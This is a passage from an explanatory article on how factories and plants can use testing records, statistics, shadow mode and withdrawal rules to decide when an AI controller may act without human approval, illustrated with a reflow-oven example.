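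An AI system's performance also depends on operating conditions. The AI in the commercial buildings saved more energy in cool weather at low cooling demand than in hot weather at high demand. It also had different actions available when outside air was cold enough to cool the water without running the chillers' compressors. A plant that had tested it only in autumn would therefore know little about how it performs in a heatwave.

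Permissions on the circuit-board line might look like this, with invented limits:

| Action | Condition | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Send a board for a second inspection | Any | Act alone, up to 30 boards an hour |
| Change an oven zone by up to 3 °C | Familiar board design, calibrated probe, steady production | Act after approval |
| Change an oven zone by up to 3 °C | New board design or overdue calibration | Recommend |
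| Release a blocked batch | Any | Recommend |
| Change a safety function | Any | No access |

Luo and colleagues made similar distinctions, though mainly because some actions were harder for the AI to learn. They did not let the AI control the order in which chillers took turns, because operators could change it only every few weeks and the AI would have had to predict equally far ahead. Fixed rules determined how many chillers to run, and the AI made faster decisions, such as what water temperature to set.

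This approach takes more work, because somebody has to write the conditions and keep them consistent. The managers of the two buildings had never had to express limits so precisely, and some combinations of limits left the AI with no permitted action. Separate limits can also fail to cover combined effects. For example, thirty inspections an hour may be harmless until another agent needs the same technician.

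Rob McGreevy, the product chief of the industrial software company AVEVA, expects AI to remain mostly advisory for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only for narrow, highly repetitive tasks. His forecast appears in *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), an MIT Technology Review Insights article that AVEVA sponsored. It is more cautious than one might expect from a vendor.

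### The guidance from CISA and its partners

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies distinguishes passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control. Companies can put passive AI's recommendations through their existing process for approving changes. For active AI that updates control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human intervention.

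The agencies also say that plant companies should test first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems outside production that include real hardware, and only then in production. The companies should also define thresholds at which control returns to non-AI systems, such as the one for automatic handback in the commercial buildings.

CISA prefers designs that send data out of the plant network without giving the AI permanent access back into it. This suits an AI that observes or recommends, but one that controls an oven needs a way to send commands in. Moving to direct control therefore adds a security risk as well as the risk of bad decisions, and a plant can't judge the security risk from the AI's good record of recommendations.

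The guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify how much evidence a plant company needs before it allows active control. All four deployments eventually let an AI act without approval for each action, which the agencies advise plant companies to limit. People still supervised the AI in all four.

### Whether the records led to wider permission

In all four deployments, the companies collected evidence before they gave the AI control, but this doesn't show that the evidence caused the decision. Gasparik and colleagues say Google moved to direct control because operators complained about the effort involved, and they don't mention a success rate the recommendations had to reach. Two years of useful recommendations probably reassured Google, and poor ones might have stopped the project, but the published account doesn't establish either.

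At the Japanese plant, the results seem to have influenced the decision, since ENEOS Materials cited a year of stable performance when it adopted the AI. However, the AI had already been controlling the column directly during the test, so the results justified making the trial permanent, not giving the AI wider permissions. The earlier move from shadow mode to control depended partly on whether experienced operators were satisfied with the AI's instructions, but the companies published no tally of the operators' judgements.

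The commercial cooling project has the best evidence that records caused a change. Engineers regularly compared the AI's decisions with those of the rule-based controller. Several times they found that the controller had taken an action the AI would also have chosen if its limits had allowed it. They then worked with Trane to relax those limits. The engineers needed a record of individual decisions because a total for energy saved couldn't have shown which limits were too tight. But the change widened the AI's range within the same permission step, and it relied on what the rule-based controller had done safely, not on a long record of good decisions by the AI.

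The published results are mostly totals, such as steam saved or energy used. A company can measure these without linking each AI decision to its outcome, so the successes are stronger evidence for the value of careful testing than for the value of complete decision records.

The four cases are also a poor guide to the chance of success. Companies publicise successful projects more readily than failures, and nobody knows how many similar projects ended without being reported. The cases aren't fully independent either, because Google and DeepMind developed both cooling systems with similar algorithms, and Yokogawa used the same learning algorithm at both process plants.

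## How much recorded evidence a wider permission needs

The four published accounts don't give the number of good decisions an AI should make before it receives direct control, but plant operators can calculate it with basic statistics. The number is often larger than they would expect, and only decisions whose outcomes someone has checked count toward it.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the oven AI makes 20 temperature changes a day, each after approval. The company will let it make changes without approval once managers are confident that fewer than 0.1% of the changes are wrong. Technicians check the result of every change and have found no wrong ones so far.

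Let p be the probability that a change is wrong. If the changes are independent of each other, the chance of n correct ones in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 clean cases, or 150 days at 20 a day, while a limit of 1% requires 299 cases, or 15 days. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives a multiplier of 4.6 instead of 3 for 99% confidence. An AI that got exactly 0.1% of its changes wrong would still produce 2,995 clean cases one time in 20.

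One wrong change raises the requirement by more than half. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker, explains the general formula for any number of failures. Applied to the oven, it gives roughly these figures:

| Wrong changes found | Checked cases needed for a 0.1% limit | Days at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 150 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 237 |
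| 2 | 6,290 | 315 |

The last two rows apply only if the company does not change the AI. Engineers usually want to fix the cause of a failure, but a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time without seeing it fail. After a fix, the count would therefore start again at zero.

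Independence is the assumption most likely to fail on a factory line. Twenty changes on one day usually involve the same solder paste, board design and temperature probe, so if one change is right, the others probably are too. In the extreme case, all the changes on one day are right or wrong together. The 150 days then provide only 150 independent cases, and the upper limit is about 2% instead of 0.1%. The actual limit will lie between these two figures, so a company should count days, board designs and paste deliveries as well as changes.

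### Rare severe accidents

If a wrong change could injure someone, an error rate of 0.1% would be far too high. To show that such an accident happens less than once in a million changes, the company would need about 3 million clean cases, which would take about 411 years at 20 a day. It could collect them in about four years from a hundred identical lines, but only if they all ran the same version under similar conditions.

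Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combines prior belief with observation. If an observer has no prior knowledge and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000. Some aircraft systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and nobody can test one for that long. Autonomous vehicles have a similar problem. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) note in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles, but they warn that showing that failure rates are very low may take an infeasible amount of failure-free operation.

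Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the common faults appear first. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 units after 130. That less than fourfold improvement took a nearly twelvefold increase in total testing time. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

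Evidence from outside the log, such as a simple design or a proof that a program never exceeds a limit, can help by justifying a stronger Bayesian prior. However, engineers may choose a prior that is too optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) addresses this risk by considering a range of priors and calculating the worst-case probability that the software will keep running without failure.

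Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject after twenty years and denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster computers now allow far more simulated tests, so the main doubt becomes whether the simulation and the program that judges its results are correct. A simulated oven could run 3 million changes overnight, but those runs would provide little evidence about a real heater that sticks in a way the simulation leaves out.

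### Why approval rates mislead

Many plants will have a record of approvals long before they have thousands of checked outcomes. A manager who sees that operators approved 98.8% of the AI's proposals may conclude that the AI is right almost 99% of the time.

Suppose 2% of 10,000 proposals are wrong, and operators catch 60% of the wrong ones and approve all the correct ones. They reject 120 proposals and approve 9,880, which is 98.8%. The approved proposals include the 80 wrong ones that nobody caught, so about 0.8% of the approved actions are wrong. Very different systems can produce the same approval rate:

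| Wrong proposals | Share of these that operators catch | Approval rate | Wrong actions among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 100% | 98.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 60% | 98.8% | 0.8% |
| 12% | 10% | 98.8% | 10.9% |

The approval rate even rises when supervision gets worse. If the operators in the second row stopped checking, perhaps because of automation bias, they would approve 100% of the proposals. If the AI in that row began to act alone, nobody would catch the 60% of wrong proposals that operators now stop, so the share of wrong actions would rise from 0.8% to 2%. A company deciding whether to let the AI act alone therefore needs to know how often the AI's proposals are wrong before people correct them.

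*The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a proposal for promoting AI agents skill by skill, uses the share of outputs that required human correction as a central measure. If a plant counts only the corrections people made, this measure leaves out the errors that reviewers missed. The proposal also includes a quality score for each output where someone has validated the scoring method, and this score could reveal those errors.

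The remedy is to check a random sample independently. A technician examines the boards affected by each selected change without seeing the AI's justification. If she checks 400 of the 9,880 approved changes, she should find about three wrong ones. If she finds exactly three, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.2%. The sample must also include rejected proposals, or it will miss the errors that operators caught. Rejected proposals have no outcome to check, so an expert has to judge them from the stored data.

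Sampling saves labour but doesn't reduce the number of checked cases the company needs. If technicians check one change in five, it takes about 750 days instead of 150 to reach 2,995 checked changes. If the checks catch only 80% of the wrong changes, a clean record supports an error-rate limit of 0.125% rather than 0.1%.

### What shadow mode can show

Shadow mode lets the plant collect cases without risk. It works well for detection because calling a joint bad doesn't change the joint, so a technician can X-ray it and count the AI's mistakes as if the AI had been in use. Shadow mode can also show how often the AI proposes a value outside its limits, how it handles missing sensor data and how many alerts it would send.

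A shadow log can't show what the AI's actions would have done. Suppose the joints are dull because of a bad batch of paste, and the AI responds to each dull joint by proposing one degree more heat. The engineer ignores the proposals and leaves the oven at 245 °C, so the log contains eight separate proposals for 246 °C, each of which looks harmless. If the AI had controlled the oven, each proposal would have raised the temperature another degree, and the seventh would have reached the AI's upper limit of 252 °C.

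The shadow log contains readings from the oven as the engineer ran it, and the AI's actions would have produced different readings. The longer the AI's choices affect later readings, the less the log can be used to predict how the AI would perform in control. A reject gate that removes one board has almost no effect on the next decision, but an oven takes minutes to settle. Shadow mode also leaves out how people react once the AI is in control, such as an engineer watching the oven less closely.

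### Judging a new policy from old logs

A plant can sometimes estimate how a new policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, would have performed by using a log of decisions made under an old one. The log must contain some variation in the actions, and the plant must know how likely each action was. The inverse-propensity estimator then gives more weight to the actions that the old policy rarely took:

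V = (1/n) × Σ r(i) × new(i) / old(i)

Here r(i) is the result of case i, for instance 1 for a good joint and 0 for a bad one, and new(i) and old(i) are the probabilities that the new and old policies would choose the logged action in that case. Pollsters use the same correction when they have interviewed too few people from one group.

Suppose a program responds to dull joints either by heating a zone by 3 °C or by leaving it alone. It chooses at random, but heats thick boards with a probability of 90% and thin boards with a probability of 20%. The log contains 200 cases, with invented results:

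| | Heated | Of these, good afterwards | Left alone | Of these, good afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick boards (100 cases) | 90 | 81 | 10 | 4 |
| Thin boards (100 cases) | 20 | 10 | 80 | 72 |

An engineer wants to know what would happen if the program always heated. Heating worked on 91 of 110 boards, or 83%, but most of those boards were thick, and thick boards benefit from heat. The estimator divides each success by the probability of heating that board, which gives (81 / 0.9 + 10 / 0.2) / 200 = 70%. The old policy made good joints on 167 of 200 boards, or 83.5%, so always heating would be considerably worse. Heating only thick boards would be better than either policy, at (81 / 0.9 + 72 / 0.8) / 200 = 90%.

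To use this method, the plant has to log the following for each decision:

- the conditions that the policy considered, such as board thickness
- the action, and the probability with which the policy chose it
- the outcome, including for cases in which the policy did nothing

Most plants don't log the probability of choosing each action, and many have none to log because a fixed rule takes the same action every time and an engineer can't state the probability that she would have chosen differently. Analysts can estimate her probabilities from past cases, but the result will be wrong if she reacted to something the log doesn't contain, such as the smell of burning flux. A plant can create usable data by choosing at random between two settings that its engineers consider equally acceptable.

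The estimator fails for actions that the old policy never took. If the oven has never run at 250 °C, the log contains no evidence about that temperature, and the formula leaves it out. Rare actions are also a problem because each one gets a large weight. In the example, each heated thin board counts five times, so one more failure among them would lower the estimate for always heating by 2.5 percentage points. When decisions affect each other, their weights multiply. A chain of ten decisions that each had a probability of one half under the old policy can receive a weight of 1,024. The method therefore works better for separate decisions about boards than for a whole afternoon of oven control.

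### The "proven in use" route

Safety engineers have argued for decades about whether a good history can justify trust in software. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, offers a route called proven in use for components that their makers did not develop according to the standard. The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1 to the strictest, SIL 4. An annex to the second edition, from IEC (2010), lists how much failure-free history each level requires. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the list, which at 95% confidence reads as follows:

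| Level | Allowed probability of failure per demand | Demands without failure | Hours without failure for continuous functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 300 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 3,000 | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 30,000 | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 300,000 | 3 billion |

A demand is an occasion when the safety function has to act. The figure of 3,000 demands for SIL 2 is close to the 2,995 oven changes because both come from the same formula. An oven optimiser is usually not a safety function, so the standard doesn't cover it, but the objections to the route still apply.

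Ladkin and Littlewood accept the mathematics but set strict conditions. The software must have a constant probability of failure, the plant must have detected every past failure, and future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as past ones. They describe software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS at all. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

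*Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”* (Ladkin, 2013) gives an invented example close to a factory's situation. A supplier has half a million failure-free hours for the software in a temperature sensor, which is enough for SIL 1 by Ladkin's calculation. A new customer's plant regularly reaches conditions that were rare in the earlier plants, and the sensor now contains newer chips that report errors more often in those conditions. The software's error log overflows, and the sensor fails about once every two weeks, while SIL 1 allows roughly one failure in ten years. The earlier record showed no sign of this because the earlier plants always shut down and restarted the sensor after such conditions.

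Daniels and Tudor reject the statistical approach more broadly. They point out that a program which mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without failure and then fail on the next leap day. They also note that DO-178C, the aviation software standard, gives no guidance on software reliability models, on the grounds that their results are too uncertain.

Schäbe and Braband (2015) show in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* that failures follow the usual statistical pattern under fairly general conditions. They require similar environments, similar components, and complete records of failures and operating times. Their examples show how demanding this is. By their rough estimate, the Therac-25 radiation machine had perhaps 50,000 hours of use without a known accident before its first reported overdose in 1985, far below the 300,000 they cite for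 even the lowest safety integrity level. The Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software from Ariane 4 and failed on its first flight because the new rocket accelerated differently.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that practitioners they respect are "dead set against" using probabilities for design faults. They reply that the uncertainty exists anyway, and that a calculation showing how little an engineer knows is useful. Their argument is convincing for the oven. Daniels and Tudor's leap-day example shows that 2,995 clean cases can't guarantee the next one, but a company that ignored the count would have even less reason to trust the AI. The count works best as a minimum. An AI shouldn't act alone until it has reached it, and even then it may have a fault that nobody has triggered.

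AI agents fit the route especially badly. An agent that searches past cases changes its behaviour as the case library grows, so its probability of failure doesn't stay constant. Random variation in its answers isn't the main obstacle, since Schäbe and Braband treat internal randomness like random influence from outside. The next edition of the standard's software part, which IEC (2025) had scheduled for September 2026, may bring changes. A draft published by BSI, the British standards body, refers to AI through a system of software technology classes.

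### New models, products and suppliers

The company may have collected 2,995 clean cases when the supplier releases a better model. On a strict reading, the company has to start again. Schäbe and Braband say that even a component with a corrected bug usually counts as a different component. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) notes that a proven-in-use claim requires an identical program file and a long history, such as a year or more, which prevents rapid improvement through retraining. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is less strict. Its rules for promoting agents require the company to show that old observations still apply, even if they were valid when recorded.

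How much survives depends on what changed.

| Change | What the company can still use | What it has to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| New temperature probe of the same type | Nearly everything, after a calibration check | A few days of comparison |
| New model version | Stored cases as a test set | Outcomes for the choices that differ |
| New board design or paste supplier | Evidence that limits, logging and handover work | Clean cases with the new product or material |
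| New AI supplier | Stored cases and outcomes | Almost everything about the AI's own behaviour |

Engineers can run a new model version on the 2,995 stored cases. Suppose it proposes the same change as the old version in 2,935 cases and a different one in 60. The recorded outcomes apply to the 2,935, and experts can concentrate on the other 60. This doesn't work if the supplier trained the new model on the same cases, because the model may have memorised the right answers. The company should therefore withhold some cases from the supplier. A stored case also contains only the first decision, so it can't show how the new model would react to the results of its own changes.

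A run of successful updates gives only limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After four good model versions, that is five in six. They add that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues propose a cautious Bayesian method for using an old system's failure history to assess its replacement.

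### Sequential testing and withdrawal

The figure of 2,995 assumes that the company sets the number in advance and decides once. In practice, managers look at the results every week, and each extra look adds a chance of approving the AI because of a lucky result. If the company plans to stop after 2,995 clean cases but extends the test to 4,740 when it finds one failure, an AI with an error rate of exactly 0.1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

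Restarting the count after every failure without changing anything is worse, because it gives the same AI a 64% chance of passing within 20 attempts. The company should restart only after someone has found and corrected the cause of the failure, and it should log every failed attempt.

Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the data, so they are particularly useful after promotion, when the company wants to notice quickly if the AI gets worse. One method keeps a running score that compares an acceptable error rate of 0.1% with an unacceptable rate of 1%. The score starts at 1. Each wrong change multiplies it by 0.01 / 0.001 = 10, and each correct change multiplies it by 0.99 / 0.999, or about 0.991. If the score falls below 1, the software resets it to 1, because otherwise a long good record could hide a sudden deterioration. The company withdraws the permission when the score reaches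 20.

With these numbers, the rule withdraws the permission after two wrong changes with no more than 177 correct ones between them. If the error rate rose to 1% and technicians checked all 20 changes a day, the rule would take about 11 days on average to withdraw the permission. If they checked one in five, it would take about 55 days, and the AI would make about 11 wrong changes in that time. At an error rate of 0.1%, the rule would withdraw the permission by mistake about once every 350 working days.

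Some events should be enough to withdraw a permission without waiting for statistics. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), a proposal for handing repeat tasks to less closely supervised routines, narrows or revokes a routine's permission when a guard rule is triggered, when its results keep diverging from those of a parallel check, or when a person revokes it. A person must authorise each promotion but need not authorise a withdrawal. *Soei* (2026), a similar proposal for coding agents, would demote an agent automatically if a model upgrade worsened its results beyond a threshold. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* also allows demotion to be faster than promotion and suggests a waiting period to stop an agent from moving back and forth between permissions. These designs have not yet been shown to work in factories.

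The asymmetry makes sense when the fallback is safe, so the company has to keep its engineers in practice at judging oven changes.

### A promotion rule for one oven change

The rule below would let the AI change an oven zone alone instead of after approval. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Set one zone within 3 °C of the approved recipe, and always between 243 and 252 °C |
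| Conditions | Familiar board design and paste, calibrated probe, same model version as in the evidence |
| Severity limit | A wrong change can spoil at most 62 boards worth $2,500, endangers nobody, and can't release boards for shipping |
| Evidence | 2,995 consecutive checked proposals without an error, covering at least 150 days, ten paste deliveries, and both summer and winter |
| Rejected proposals | Count as errors unless an independent expert finds them correct |
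| Decision | The production manager signs, and the quality engineer can refuse |
| First three months | One line only, with technicians checking every change; one in five after that |
| Immediate withdrawal | Breached limit, failed log, overdue calibration or new model version |
| Statistical withdrawal | Running score of 20, as described above |
| Return | Cause found and corrected, then a new count |

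Measuring the 3 °C from the recipe instead of the current setting prevents the gradual drift that shadow mode can miss. The severity limit assumes that the line holds all boards after a change until technicians have X-rayed a few of them 30 minutes later. About 62 boards go through in that time. The limit depends on that hold and on the PLC. A good record can't replace either, because statistics can show that errors are rare but don't limit the damage from a single error.

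The AI in the approval example would fail this rule quickly. Operators approved 98.8% of its proposals, but 2% of all its proposals were wrong, so it would have only a 0.2% chance of producing even 299 clean cases.

If technicians X-ray five boards after each change, at two minutes a board, the 2,995 checks needed for an error limit of 0.1% take about 500 hours. At that error rate, the line would lose up to $2,500 about once every 50 days. A company could accept a limit of 1%, which takes 50 hours of checks, but it might then lose a batch every five days.

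Starting with one line limits the damage if the evidence was misleading. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes a similar idea for autonomous vehicles, called "confidence bootstrapping". It cites Bishop and colleagues, who consider the practice inevitable because safety claims made before deployment have a real chance of being wrong. They offer a method for limiting the risk as deployment grows.

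### Actions that should not depend on statistics alone

Many engineers would object to any such rule for actions that can injure people, such as releasing a blocked batch. A plant with 40 releases a shift could collect 2,995 cases in 75 shifts, and X-rays might show that all the batches were good. But injuries like the burned hand from the charger are rare and come to light months later, so the plant would expect to see none in so few cases, whether or not the AI was safe enough. Engineers might also object that the people at risk are customers, who have no say in the rule.

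One reply is that people make mistakes too, and nobody requires a shift engineer to show a record of 3 million clean releases. Littlewood and Strigini make a related point about surgery, where human error is common enough that even a moderately dependable robot could often reduce the risk. If random checks showed that the AI released fewer bad batches than the engineers did, leaving the decision to the engineers could harm customers. However, engineers tend to make different mistakes from each other, while copies of one model can make the same mistake on every line on the same day.

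The nuclear industry handles this problem by requiring less reliability from the software and making separate safety mechanisms provide the rest of the protection. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidance from the early 1990s under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives the requirement for the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B power station as one failure in 1,000 demands, the same 0.1% as for the oven.

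A factory can do the same for released batches by adding an electrical and thermal test that the AI can't bypass. If the test reliably stops dangerous boards, a wrong release costs money instead of causing an injury, and the company can treat releases like the oven change. If no such test exists, the AI should only recommend releases, however good its record is.
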